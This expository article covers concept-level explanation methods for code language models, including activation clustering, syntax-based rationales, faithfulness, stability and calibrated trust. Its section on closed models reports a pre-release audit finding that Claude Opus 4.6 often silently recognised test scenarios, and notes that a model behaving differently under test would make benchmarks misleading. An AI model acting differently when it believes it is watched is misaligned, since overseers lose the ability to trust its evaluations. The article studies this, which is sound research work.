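# Trustworthiness of concept-level explanations for code language models

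## Code language models and explanations in terms of concepts

A code language model is a language model trained wholly or partly on source code. Programmers use these models to write and complete software and to classify and review it, for instance by flagging functions that may contain a security flaw. A concept-level explanation accounts for such a model's behaviour in terms of concepts, which are properties of code that a programmer would name, such as a loop, a comparison operator or a freed pointer. Earlier explanation methods mostly score tokens, the small pieces of text that a model takes in. Concept-level methods for code date mainly from 2025 and 2026, and researchers have tried them mostly on small models whose internals anyone can download.

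### Tokens, activations and the syntax tree

A language model assigns probabilities to strings of tokens and learns by predicting tokens from a fixed vocabulary (La Malfa, Petrov and colleagues, *Language-Models-as-a-Service*, 2023). A separate program, the tokenizer, first splits the text into tokens. Models that detect vulnerabilities in code mostly use byte pair encoding, which starts from single characters and merges pairs that often occur together. A common word therefore ends up as one token and a rare one as several. These splits may not fall where a programmer would make them. *Enabling Global, Human-Centered Explanations for LLMs* (Khati, Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the call `readFile()`, which a tokenizer splits into "read", "File" and further pieces.

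The model turns each token into a list of numbers, called its embedding, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention computes how much weight each token gives to the other tokens (only the earlier ones, in most models that generate text) and mixes in their numbers accordingly. The list that a layer outputs for a token is that token's activation at that layer. CodeBERT, a small model often used in this research, has 12 layers.

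Consider the less-than sign in three pieces of code:

```
if (count < limit)
List<String> names;
<?php echo $total;
```

The character `<` compares two numbers in `count < limit`, opens the brackets around the element type in Java's `List<String>`, and starts the PHP opening tag `<?php`. If the tokenizer makes `<` a separate token each time, the embedding that enters the first layer is the same in all three cases, apart from information about position. The activations differ because attention has mixed `count` and `limit` into the first and `List` and `String` into the second. A model's activations can therefore hold information about the role of `<` that the token alone lacks.

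Programming tools determine that role differently. A parser divides a program into its grammatical parts (statements, expressions, identifiers) and arranges them in a syntax tree, with larger parts above the smaller ones they contain. In the tree for the first line, the sign sits inside a comparison, between its two operands. In the tree for the second, it belongs to a type. The parser follows the grammar of the language, so this involves no guesswork, and free parsers such as Tree-sitter cover many languages. But the tree describes the program, not the language model's processing of it. Most of the difficulty of the subject comes from determining whether a model computes anything corresponding to "comparison" when it processes that line.

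The answer may also depend on the layer. *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* (2025) reports experiments with probes, small classifiers that try to read a property off a model's activations. In the two models studied, probes recovered the type of syntax-tree node best from the earliest layers. Their accuracy was lowest in the middle layers, where the activations captured the logic of an algorithm largely independently of its programming language. Grammatical information became easier to recover again towards the final layers, where the model has to produce valid code. A method that takes its concepts from one layer may miss information in another.

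### What a token score contains

Token-level attribution scores each input token by how much it contributed to one prediction. The standard example is Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017).

Let F be the probability of Java given by a classifier that identifies a snippet's programming language. The gradient of F with respect to one input number measures how fast F changes when that number changes slightly. Using the gradient itself as the score fails wherever the output has levelled off. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a network with a single input, whose output rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so the only input gets no credit for the output.

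Integrated Gradients avoids this by comparing the input x with a baseline x′ that represents the absence of any signal (for text, an embedding of all zeros works well). It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input and collects the gradients on the way:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

The score of input number i is the difference between its actual value and its baseline value, times the average gradient along the path. The variable α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the one-input network, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 on the second half, so the average is ½ and the score is 2 × ½ = 1, which is the whole output. In general, the scores always add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. In practice, a program replaces the integral with a sum over some 20 to 300 points, then adds up the scores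 of all the numbers in a token's embedding to get one score for the token. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) still ranks the method as the most widely used of those that integrate gradients along a path.

Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the classifier gives Java a probability of 0.9 for some snippet and 0.2 at the baseline. The tokens share the difference of 0.7, and the less-than sign receives 0.4, far more than any other token. An engineer can conclude that the prediction depended heavily on the sign, but not whether it did so for a good reason. If the model represented the sign as a type bracket, it had decent evidence for Java, although C++ and C# use similar brackets. A comparison would be hardly any evidence, since so many languages write "less than" the same way. For a prediction of PHP, a sign that opens a PHP block is nearly conclusive evidence.

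An engineer can look at the snippet and see whether the less-than sign is a type bracket or a comparison, but that doesn't show how the model used the sign. A model that had only learned that Java files in its training data contain many less-than signs could give the type bracket the same score of 0.4 as a model that distinguished brackets from comparisons.

A second gap is that a list of separate scores is a poor record of how tokens act together. The sign is a type bracket because of the tokens around it. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two inputs. With inputs of 1 and 3 and a baseline of 0 for both, Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first input and none to the second, even though setting the second to 0 would reduce the output to 0. They state in their conclusion that they have not addressed interactions between inputs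 or the logic the network employs.

### From tokens to concepts

A concept-level explanation is meant to identify the role a token plays, which an attribution score leaves out. In *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models* (2025), the source of the less-than example, Sharma, Pungliya and colleagues first use Integrated Gradients to find the tokens that mattered most, then look at which other tokens have similar activations. If the less-than sign falls into a group with `>`, `==` and `!=`, they infer that the model has formed something like the concept of a comparison. In one of their PHP examples, the group instead suggests the opening of a PHP block. The explanation would then be "the less-than sign mattered, and the model represents it here as a block opener". Unlike a score of 0.4, this gives an engineer a claim about the token's role to dispute.

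The extra information adds ways for an explanation to be wrong. Each group needs a name, and the name may not fit. Sharma and colleagues had a language model, GPT-4o, write the labels. Their early prompts left out the lines of code the tokens came from, and GPT-4o labelled the less-than sign "Opening Bracket" where it marked a type constraint. Even a well-named group only shows how the code model's activations are arranged, and that arrangement may not have produced the prediction.

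Grouping tokens by the similarity of their activations is one of four main ways to obtain concepts. It doesn't require a list of concepts in advance, because the groups, called latent clusters, are derived from the model's activations and named afterward.

The framework of Khati and colleagues starts instead from the syntax tree. It finds the tokens that influenced a prediction and sorts them into grammatical categories, so that `if` counts towards conditionals. The concepts are ones programmers already use, and they are defined without reference to the model's activations.

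A third approach starts with human-labelled examples, such as snippets with and without error handling, and looks for a direction in activation space along which the two sets differ. Researchers then use how far a new activation lies along this concept direction to measure how strongly the concept is present.

Finally, researchers can train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few directions from a large learned set. Researchers don't choose these directions, called features, in advance. They attach plain-language descriptions to features and other abstractions, a practice that *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025) surveys.

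### One prediction or many, and for whom

An explanation is local if it concerns one prediction and global if it concerns a model's behaviour over a whole dataset. Everything said so far about the score of 0.4 is local. A global explanation would give how often, across several thousand Java snippets, the decisive less-than sign was a type bracket and how often it was a comparison.

Khati and colleagues show why the difference matters with a Python code completion model that has just generated `else`. Their method selects the prompt tokens that best explain this output: "if", as expected, but also "Python", "self", "context", an equals sign and a line break. A reader could conclude from this one case that the model had connected `else` to the preceding `if`, or that it was responding to whatever tokens were nearby. A claim such as "the model consistently understands conditional logic" is about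 many cases, so only evidence from many cases can refute it.

The kind of explanation needed depends on who is asking. A developer deciding whether to accept a suggested completion wants an immediate explanation of that completion. But the most capable models are mostly available only as paid services, and La Malfa and colleagues point out that techniques requiring access to a model's internals can't be applied to those. The developer's assistant is therefore quite likely to be a model for which nobody outside the company can compute gradients or cluster activations.

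Vulnerability detectors that use machine learning typically flag a whole function, and according to *A Systematic Literature Review on Detecting Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* (2025), the current ones based on language models offer little insight into why. A security reviewer sorting through the warnings would like an explanation that leads to the faulty line, but explanations can point to the wrong lines. Pintore, Piras and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Evaluating Line-level Localization Ability of Learning-based Code Vulnerability Detection Models*. A version of CodeBERT correctly classified a real function as vulnerable, but the explanation gave the highest scores to lines 3 and 5, while the flaw was in line 4. They also found, across several detectors and datasets, that lines without any vulnerability consistently influenced the predictions.

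An engineer auditing a model before release is more interested in patterns across its predictions than in its prediction for any single function. *VISION* (2025) describes a detector, a network that works on graphs of code and not a language model, applied to a function that failed to validate its input. The attribution centred on `EPERM`, a standard error code with no real bearing on whether the flaw is present, and gave almost no weight to the variables involved in the missing check. If that pattern recurs across a dataset, the detector has learned a shortcut and will fail on code that reports its errors differently.

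### Faithfulness, plausibility and stability

In the case of lines 3 and 5, the detector may have relied on the wrong lines and got the right answer by chance or because it tends to give that answer. Or it may have relied on line 4, and the attribution method identified the wrong lines. Sundararajan and colleagues could not think of an empirical test that would distinguish errors in the model from errors in the attribution method, so they argued from axioms instead.

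The property in doubt is faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model computed. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to a person, whether or not it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers often fail to distinguish the two and that this is dangerous, because a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words in a text when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions because sensible-looking highlights accompany right answers, but the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers.

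Human approval therefore can't measure faithfulness. Neither can agreement with a correct answer, because if the model relied on the wrong lines, a faithful explanation has to point to them. Concept-level explanations are especially easy to mistake for faithful ones, because a phrase like "type bracket" sounds natural to any Java programmer whether or not the model computed anything of the sort.

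Jacovi and Goldberg also advise against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Any explanation short enough to read leaves something out, so somebody can always find an input on which it misleads. It is more useful to ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs. Researchers have not yet settled how to measure this. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that they can't observe a model's decision process directly, so they use proxies that make different assumptions and can lead to different verdicts.

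Stability, the last of the three, is how little an explanation changes when the input changes in ways that should not matter. In *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) call it robustness. To measure it, they divide the change in the explanation by the change in the input and search nearby inputs for the largest ratio. For one photograph of a dog, they found an altered version that looks almost identical. The classifier gave its label nearly the same probability for both versions (0.7308 and 0.7307), but the two explanations were very different.

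For program text, the natural substitute for a faint change in brightness is a meaning-preserving edit, which changes a program's text but not its behaviour. Renaming `names` to `items` in the Java line above is one example. Ideally, an explanation that labels the less-than sign as a type bracket before the renaming would still do so afterwards.

Stability is easier to measure than faithfulness but can't substitute for it. A method that gave the same explanation for every program would be perfectly stable, even if that explanation were unfaithful. The model itself may also be unstable. *A Systematic Literature Review on Detecting Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* reports that vulnerability detectors perform worse when variables are renamed or code is reordered. An explanation that changed along with such a detector's behavior would score badly on stability but might still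 be faithful.

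## From transparency to trust: the argument and its objections

Papers on concept-level explanations usually begin with trust. Khati and colleagues hold that researchers should now ask whether people can trust code language models, and no longer only whether the models can produce correct code. Sharma and colleagues present their method as a response to demands for trust, transparency and robustness. Written out in steps, the argument behind such papers runs as follows:

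1. Accuracy scores hide a model's reliance on accidental cues, which are features that accompany the right answer in the data but have no real bearing on it.
2. People reason about programs in concepts, not in tokens.
3. An explanation in terms of concepts therefore exposes reliance on accidental cues to the people who read it.
4. So concept-level explanations let people trust a model where it deserves trust and distrust it where it doesn't.

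The first three steps are empirical claims, and the evidence for them is very uneven.

### How well the premises hold up

The claim about accuracy scores has the best support. Weissberg, Pirch and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Vulnerability Discovery through the Lens of Code Metrics*, compared language models with a classifier that receives only 23 numbers about each function instead of its code, such as its number of loops, `goto` statements and pointer dereferences. Their test data came from PrimeVul, a collection of about 220,000 C and C++ functions, of which 6,062 are vulnerable. They scored each detector by F1, which combines the share of warnings that are right with the share of flaws found. A perfect detector scores 100, and random guessing scored 4.42. The classifier scored 20.32, and UniXcoder, the best of the language models, scored 20.69. A classifier given only one of the 23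 numbers still achieved over 90% of the language models' performance.

Two detectors can get equal scores by different means, so Weissberg and colleagues also changed the value of a metric and observed how the language models' predictions responded. The predictions tended to shift in proportion. The researchers conclude that the models rely on information equivalent, though not necessarily identical, to such metrics. None of the models they tested is newer than 2024.

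High F1 scores are more likely to mislead buyers than low ones, since a score of 20 would put most buyers off anyway. In *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (2024), a classifier restricted to accidental features reached an F1 score of 86% on BigVul, a popular dataset on which the best published detector scored 96%. On another dataset, DiverseVul, the same approach scored only 11%, compared with 48% for the best detector, so the problem depends heavily on the data. These results also don't establish whether the leading detectors actually use the accidental features.

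Das, Fabiha and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Learning the Right Features?*, came closer to answering that by editing programs. When an edit removed the features that made a function vulnerable, five detectors still classified it as vulnerable in about 84% of cases on average. *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?* (2026) reports a related weakness: models had great difficulty learning from pairs of a vulnerable function and its patched version, which differ very little. Models trained to write out their reasoning were steadier, so the weakness may depend partly on the training method.

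Much less evidence supports the claim that people reason in concepts. Khati and colleagues cite earlier work for it, and Vitale, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks*, simply assert that developers don't reason one token at a time. Few programmers would disagree, but the argument needs the stronger claim that readers can tell a good reason from a bad one once it is put in concepts. Khati and colleagues found that a small Python completion model relied heavily on indentation, which they count as a shallow cue. But indentation is part of Python's grammar. It determines which `if` an `else` belongs to, so a programmer could reasonably think the model should rely on it.

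The claim that explanations expose accidental cues is the weakest of the three. The most direct test comes from image models. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers to depend on a planted cue, either a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They then showed 200 people predictions from a dog-breed classifier, with or without explanations, and asked how likely they were to recommend it for deployment. One of the explanation methods scored how much the classifier depended on concepts that a person had named beforehand.

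Participants who did not know about the planted cue failed to detect it with any of the methods. Among those who had been warned, only the concept-based method helped, and only when the cue was visible. The result therefore favours concepts over token-style attribution, but only for checking an existing suspicion. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, proposes a different measure by which some explanations may reveal unknown cues.

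How far this carries over to code is uncertain. Latent clusters and sparse autoencoder features remove one obstacle, because nobody has to name the cue in advance. A bigger obstacle may be that some cues aren't visible in any particular token. Several of the metrics in Weissberg and colleagues' study, such as the size of the syntax tree, describe a whole function. If a detector mostly responds to length, an explanation that names the roles of its highest-scoring tokens could look sensible and still miss this.

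### When trust is warranted

The argument's conclusion concerns the right amount of trust, which may be less than people had before. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020) define trust precisely. A person trusts a model to keep a contract if they perceive it as capable of doing so and accept the risk that it won't. The contract has to be explicit, such as "this detector catches buffer overflows in our C code" rather than "this detector is good."

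Trust is warranted if the model's actual trustworthiness causes it. Jacovi and colleagues turn this into an experiment in which researchers measure people's trust, secretly make the model worse (or better), and measure trust again. If a reviewer trusts a detector because its explanations are fluent, and the explanations remain just as fluent after someone damages the detector, the reviewer's trust won't change. That trust was therefore unwarranted, even if the original detector was excellent. Likewise, distrust is warranted if the model's failings cause it.

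Calibrated trust means relying on a model as much as its measured reliability warrants, and no more. An explanation can improve calibration without improving the model. Suppose a hypothetical detector gives the right verdict for 95 of 100 functions that index arrays and for 5 of 100 that free memory by hand. Its overall accuracy is 50%, no better than chance, but a reviewer who knows about the split can rely on it for array code and disregard it for the rest. Jacovi and colleagues describe trust in a model's correctness as a matter of knowing this kind of pattern.

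Explanations are often more valuable when they reduce trust. If an explanation shows an engineer that a detector has fixated on the error code `EPERM`, the engineer should rely on the detector less, and the explanation has succeeded if they do. Vitale and colleagues want developers to have "evidence-based trust", which lies between accepting every suggestion and checking everything again. Researchers who only ask users whether they feel more confident can't distinguish this kind of trust from persuasion.

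### Five questions about an explanation

To see what the conclusion requires, suppose a detector flags a C function and gives the explanation "the pointer `buf` is used after the program has freed it". A security reviewer could ask five questions about this explanation.

1. Is the concept correctly labelled? The group of tokens behind the phrase might contain every call to `free`, including those after which nothing touches the pointer.
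2. Does the concept hold still when the program's meaning does, and move when the meaning moves? It should survive the renaming of `buf`. It should disappear if somebody moves the call to `free` below the last use of the pointer.
3. Does it predict outcomes on unseen code? In projects that played no part in building the explanation, functions with the concept should contain the flaw more often than functions without it.
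4. Does the model use it? If researchers remove the concept from the model's activations, the verdict should change.
5. Do people decide better with it? Reviewers who see the explanation should act on more of the correct warnings and dismiss more of the false ones.

A good answer to one of these questions doesn't guarantee a good answer to another. Sharma and colleagues treat the grouping of the less-than sign with other comparison operators as evidence that the model relied on a meaningful feature, but a concept can be labeled correctly even if the model didn't use it. A concept can also predict flaws well without affecting the model's verdict, so a probe on the model's activations may help flag flaws even if it doesn't explain the verdict.

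The job determines how many of the questions matter. A reviewer with 400 warnings to sort can do a lot with reliable warnings alone, but an auditor who wants to know whether a detector will work on an unfamiliar codebase needs to know what the detector bases its predictions on.

Jacovi and Goldberg's distinction between plausibility and faithfulness challenges the whole argument, because none of the argument's premises guarantees that the model computed the named concept. In their example, a judge receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but false account of the model's reasoning. They argue that the judge can't detect the error, because anyone who understood the model well enough to detect it wouldn't need the explanation.

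Defenders of concept-level explanations can reply that an explanation is a hypothesis that researchers can test by intervening on the model. Researchers can then say for which models and inputs it holds well enough to be useful. This seems right, but it changes the argument, because trust then comes from the tests. The explanation's familiar terms only make it easier to work out what to test.

### Models that are interpretable by construction

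Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that explaining opaque models is the wrong approach when a decision can seriously harm someone. She defines an explanation as a second model that imitates the first. The imitation can't be perfect, or it could replace the original. An explanation that agrees with the original 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and the user doesn't know when.

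Agreement on outputs isn't enough either. Suppose a model predicts rearrest from age and criminal history, both of which are correlated with race in the data. A second model could reproduce its predictions fairly accurately with a rule based on race, but would then give a false account of how the original works. Rudin proposes instead building models that people can follow, such as a short list of if-then rules. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) restates her proposal as a rule that nobody should use an opaque model for high-stakes decisions unless they can prove that no interpretable one is similarly accurate.

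Part of this criticism doesn't apply to concept-level explanations, since many of them draw on the model's own activations instead of imitating its outputs. Some of it still does, because Sharma and colleagues train a small classifier to assign each important token to a concept, and that classifier can make mistakes. One of Rudin's complaints, however, supports the use of concepts. She shows two heat maps of the same photograph, one with the evidence for "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same. A heat map shows which parts of an image a network uses but not how it uses them, and the score for the less-than sign has the same gap.

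The main reply is that an interpretable alternative may not exist for code. Rudin's claim about accuracy mainly concerns structured data, where each input is already a meaningful quantity such as age. It is hard to imagine a short list of rules that could write a working program from an English description.

The reply is much weaker for vulnerability detection. Weissberg and colleagues' 23 metrics are structured data with meaningful features, and a classifier that uses all of them did as well as the language models. That classifier combines several learning methods and has about 7 million parameters, so it isn't interpretable in Rudin's sense. A classifier that uses only one metric is interpretable, and it performed almost as well. A team that chose it over the language models in that study would have lost very little performance, though its detector would still have been poor.

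Jacovi and Goldberg add that the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" needs checking like any other. Researchers once regarded attention weights as a built-in explanation, until several studies cast doubt on whether the weights reflect how models reach their answers. The same caution applies to detectors trained to predict named concepts along with the verdict, which are a compromise between the two camps.

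### Testing the code instead

People can check code directly, unlike a prediction about a defendant. A developer who gets a sorting function from a model can run it on a few hundred lists, check it with a static analyser (a program that looks for known kinds of mistakes without running the code), or sometimes prove that it always returns a sorted list. One could therefore object that if the function is correct, it doesn't matter what the model computed while generating it.

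Jacovi and colleagues would call the resulting confidence extrinsic trust, since it rests on the model's behaviour. Intrinsic trust rests on seeing that a model's reasoning is sound. They compare the model to a doctor, whom patients may trust because of a long record of correct diagnoses or because the doctor cites good studies. Both kinds can be warranted.

The usual reply is that a test checks one output, while an explanation may reveal a pattern across outputs. Suppose a model writes database queries that paste user input directly into the query text whenever the surrounding file does so. The generated functions pass their tests because the queries return the right rows, but they also let an attacker insert commands. An auditor who learns that the model follows the style of the surrounding file can tell which projects are at risk, including those the model hasn't written code for yet.

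Ordinary checks are weakest for security flaws of this kind. *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* (Wiryadi, 2026) cites audits in which 24–29% of Python and JavaScript snippets from AI assistants had at least one security weakness. Static analysers could catch some of these, but Wiryadi notes that they raise many false alarms even on small, hand-made benchmarks. Vitale and colleagues point out that a developer who double-checks everything loses the time the model was supposed to save.

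The reply fails, however, if it depends on explanations being the only way to reveal habits. An engineer who suspects the query habit can have the model complete a thousand files in each style and count the unsafe queries. Without any concept-level explanation, Weissberg and colleagues and Das and colleagues found reliance on accidental cues in much the same way, by changing the inputs and recording the outputs. An explanation can suggest which habit to test for. That is valuable when nobody has thought of the habit, but the participants in Adebayo and colleagues' study got no help in that situation.

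A model's habit is a fault only if it produces bad code, and showing that it does requires checking the code. When a proof covers the property that matters, such as memory safety, the model's habits don't affect whether the program has that property.

The case for explanations is stronger when the model outputs a verdict, such as "this function is safe". A reviewer can't run a verdict, and checking it independently means repeating the review. Testing the model also provides little evidence about how it will perform on code unlike the test cases. Jacovi and colleagues make extrinsic trust conditional on the test cases resembling the model's inputs in use, which is difficult to guarantee for a detector that a company is about to run on its private code.

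### Closed models and what their developers report

Most of the evidence on concept-level explanations comes from models that few programmers would choose today. Khati and colleagues used one with 110 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and one with 400 million. Sharma and colleagues used three open models, two of them small and several years old. Meanwhile, coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI Codex, which write and change code with little supervision, account for a growing share of production software. Wiryadi notes that the most widely used agents have closed weights, so outside researchers cannot examine their activations.

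Closed access creates another problem. La Malfa and colleagues observe that providers often replace their models, sometimes with little notice, so an explanation researchers have checked for one version may not hold for the next. Asking the model to explain itself doesn't solve this problem, because the model generates that explanation in the same way as any other output.

One way to study a closed model is to vary its input. Vitale and colleagues' FeatureSHAP divides a prompt into meaningful parts, such as the task, a rule about upper and lower case, and a definition of which letters count as vowels. It runs the model with different combinations of these parts, compares the outputs, and scores each part by how much difference it made on average. This needs no access to activations, but it explains the output by parts of the prompt, not by anything the model represents. A requirement's score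 can also be ambiguous when it is close to zero, because the model may have ignored the requirement or may have been going to satisfy it anyway.

Wiryadi instead suggests running an open model as a reviewer over the agent's code and reading the reviewer's activations. In early tests, this method distinguished flawed functions from their repaired versions somewhat better than chance. A team could do this on its own machines, but the explanations would describe how the reviewer processed the code, not why the agent wrote it.

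The developers of closed models can look inside them, and they publish some of what they find in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. In the card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), Anthropic says its safety assessment included experiments with three kinds of tool for examining the model's internals: sparse autoencoder features, attribution graphs (diagrams of which internal features influence which others) and activation oracles (models trained to answer questions about another model's activations). The card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) has sections on monitoring activations during training and on the internal representations behind destructive actions. *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of that card, reports that some features are labelled "unsafe/risky code patterns" and "rootkit/backdoor".

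Noqta, a secondary source, reports that Anthropic translated the activations of Claude Opus 4.6 into plain English during an audit before release. In roughly 16% of destructive code tasks and 26% of coding benchmark prompts, the translations indicated that the model had recognised the task as a test without saying so. This sign was much rarer in real conversations. A model that recognises a test may not behave differently in it, but if it does, good benchmark results are a poor guide to its behaviour in use, and only evidence from inside the model might reveal that.

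Concept-level analysis exists for models far more capable than CodeBERT, and some of it concerns coding tasks. But these examples are about an agent's conduct, such as whether it will do damage or detects that it is being tested. They don't help a developer decide whether to accept a particular function. Outsiders also can't repeat the analysis without the weights. Jacovi and colleagues describe trust by proxy, in which non-experts rely on the judgement of experts who have examined a model, but warn that these experts may not bear the same risk as the users. In this case, the experts work for the company that sells the model.

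## How concept-level explanations are built

Each of the four main ways to obtain concepts involves decisions that a reader of the explanation can't see, such as which tokens to leave out or what to compare a concept with. Changing one of these decisions can change the explanation, even when the model and its prediction stay the same.

### Clusters of activations

Sharma and colleagues published their method, Code Concept Analysis (CoCoA), in October 2025. They first build a set of concepts for a model and then use those concepts to explain its individual predictions.

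To build the stock, they run programs from CodeNet, a large public collection of code submissions, through the model and record the activation of every token at a given layer. Each occurrence of `<` therefore contributes its own list of numbers. An algorithm called K-means then sorts the occurrences into K groups by looking for K central points that make this sum as small as possible:

Σⱼ minₖ ‖zⱼ − cₖ‖²

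Here zⱼ is the activation of token occurrence j, and cₖ is the centre of group k. The algorithm assigns every occurrence to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing.

Researchers must choose K, the number of groups. A common approach is to try several values and look for the point after which extra groups stop helping much, but Sharma and colleagues found no clear cutoff and settled on 350. Using far fewer groups might put comparisons and type brackets together, while using far more might split the comparison operators into several groups, so whether a model "has" a concept of comparison depends partly on K. CoCoA adapts a method developed for ordinary text in *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* (Yu, Dalvi and colleagues, 2024), which used 400 or 600 groups depending on the task. A later reimplementation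 in *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (2025) used 400.

Before clustering, Sharma and colleagues drop every token that occurs more than 15,000 times, such as `int`, `{` and `;`, because such common tokens form huge, uninformative clusters. They also discard any cluster with more than 15,000 tokens. They acknowledge that attribution methods tend to focus on syntactic tokens, so CoCoA may have no concept for the braces and semicolons that an attribution method highlights.

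Yu and colleagues instead kept at most 20 randomly chosen occurrences of each word and removed only words that occurred fewer than five times. This cap would keep semicolons in the analysis without letting them dominate it, although 20 occurrences of `<` could easily miss a rare use. The effect of CoCoA's limit of 15,000 occurrences also depends on the amount of code, which the paper gives as 30,000 snippets in the main text and about 4,000 in the appendix. Far fewer tokens would reach the limit in the smaller set.

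The explanation also depends on which layer is analysed. Yu and colleagues looked at the word that contributed most to a model's prediction for a negative film review. At the bottom of the network, the word was grouped with comparative and superlative adjectives, both favourable and unfavourable. In the middle layers, it was grouped with negative adjectives and adverbs. The same prediction could therefore be explained by "comparative adjective" or "negative description". Yu and colleagues concentrated on the last layer because its groups fitted the predictions best. This fit is a good reason to expect plausible explanations, but it doesn't show that they are faithful.

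### Naming a cluster and assigning tokens to it

Sharma and colleagues label the clusters in two ways. A cluster gets a syntactic label if at least 90% of its tokens share a category in the syntax tree. For labels that describe what the tokens do, computer science students first annotated 500 clusters by hand. A language model was then given the tokens and lines of code that contain them, and it returned a label, a few tags and a short description. The researchers condensed 1,724 raw labels into 43 standard tags. The paper names GPT-4o as the labelling model in some places and Gemini 2.0 Flash in another, so anyone repeating the work would have to guess which to use and might get different labels for the same clusters.

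To explain a prediction, the method keeps the tokens with the highest Integrated Gradients scores that together hold 50% of the total attribution. In the invented Java example, the tokens shared a difference of 0.7 and the less-than sign received 0.4. That is more than half, so the method would explain only the less-than sign. Scores can also be negative, so a user has to decide whether evidence against the prediction counts towards the total.

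The classifier that assigns each remaining token to a cluster is a logistic regression, which gives cluster k the probability

P(k | z) = exp(wₖ · z + bₖ) / Σₘ exp(wₘ · z + bₘ)

where z is the token's activation. The classifier learns the weights w and b from the tokens already in clusters. The probabilities always add up to 1, and there is no option for "none of these". If a semicolon survived the 50% cut, the classifier would put it in a group that had formed without any semicolons. A user could guard against this by rejecting tokens whose activations lie far from every centre.

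Sometimes the highest-scoring token is a special marker rather than part of the program. Models like CodeBERT put this marker at the start of each input and use its activation to represent the whole snippet during classification. Yu and colleagues found that the marker received the most attribution in the last layer of their sentiment model, where its cluster was a group of similar sentences. For this case, Sharma and colleagues use a separate prompt to ask a language model what the snippet has in common with the others in its group. The answer describes a resemblance between snippets, so it can't explain the role of an individual token, such as a less-than sign.

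In CoCoA, a language model also writes the final explanation. When the task is to identify a programming language, the prompt states which language the code is in and asks whether the cluster helps to predict that language. Yu and colleagues, by contrast, withheld both the prediction and the correct answer from their language model to avoid biasing it. A language model told that the code is PHP can probably produce a PHP-related reason for many different groups of tokens. The closing sentence of a CoCoA explanation is therefore weaker evidence about the code model than the list of tokens in the cluster.

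### Influential tokens sorted by syntax

Khati and colleagues presented their framework, CodeQ, at the software engineering conference ICSE in 2026. Instead of gradients, it uses a technique from Vafa, Blei and colleagues (2021), in *Rationales for Sequential Predictions*. They define the best rationale for a predicted token as the smallest set of earlier tokens from which the model would still make the same prediction:

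minimise |S| subject to arg maxᵥ P(v | S) = w

Here w is the token the model predicted from the full context, S is a set of context tokens, and v runs over the vocabulary. Checking every possible set would take far too long, so Vafa and colleagues build one greedily. They start with an empty set and repeatedly add the token that helps most:

S ← S ∪ {j*}, where j* = arg maxⱼ P(w | S ∪ {j})

The search stops once w is the model's top prediction. In the paper's example, the model has predicted the word "bark" and the rationale so far contains only "dogs". Adding "loud" gives "bark" a probability of 0.41, while adding "hungry" gives it 0.13 and adding "The" gives it 0.04, so "loud" joins the rationale.

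Vafa and colleagues tested the method on prompts in which a model had to complete a word pair, such as a country and its capital, after an irrelevant sentence. Greedy rationales averaged 7.1 tokens, while sets built in order of Integrated Gradients scores averaged 28.1. In 40 cases where the researchers also found the shortest possible rationale by exhaustive search, the greedy rationales were only about 1.2 times as long. But 57% of the greedy rationales still included at least one token from the irrelevant sentence, which was the lowest rate of any method tested.

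Khati and colleagues preferred greedy search to KernelSHAP, a common method that removes parts of the input in many combinations, partly because of the computation KernelSHAP requires. They estimate that KernelSHAP needs about 3,048 model runs to explain one prediction from a 500-token prompt. For a prompt of that length, greedy search needs 3,479 runs to find a seven-token rationale, the size of the one in their `else` example. Any saving therefore comes from shorter inputs, since each greedy run contains at most seven tokens.

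They also describe greedy rationales as faithful by design because the selected tokens preserve the prediction, but this claim is too strong. A rationale shows that certain tokens are enough on their own, but the model may have used others when it had the whole prompt. If a function contains two `if` statements, either might be enough to predict `else`, but the search returns only one answer and doesn't show that there was another.

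### Is it still the same model?

Language models learn from complete text, so they can make absurd predictions from a few scattered tokens. When GPT-2 was given only the word "the" from somewhere other than the start of a text, its top prediction for the next word was another "the". A rationale built from such predictions would be meaningless, so Vafa and colleagues train the model further on text with randomly missing words. Khati and colleagues did the same with their Python model, using a dropout rate of 0.5 for 60,000 training steps.

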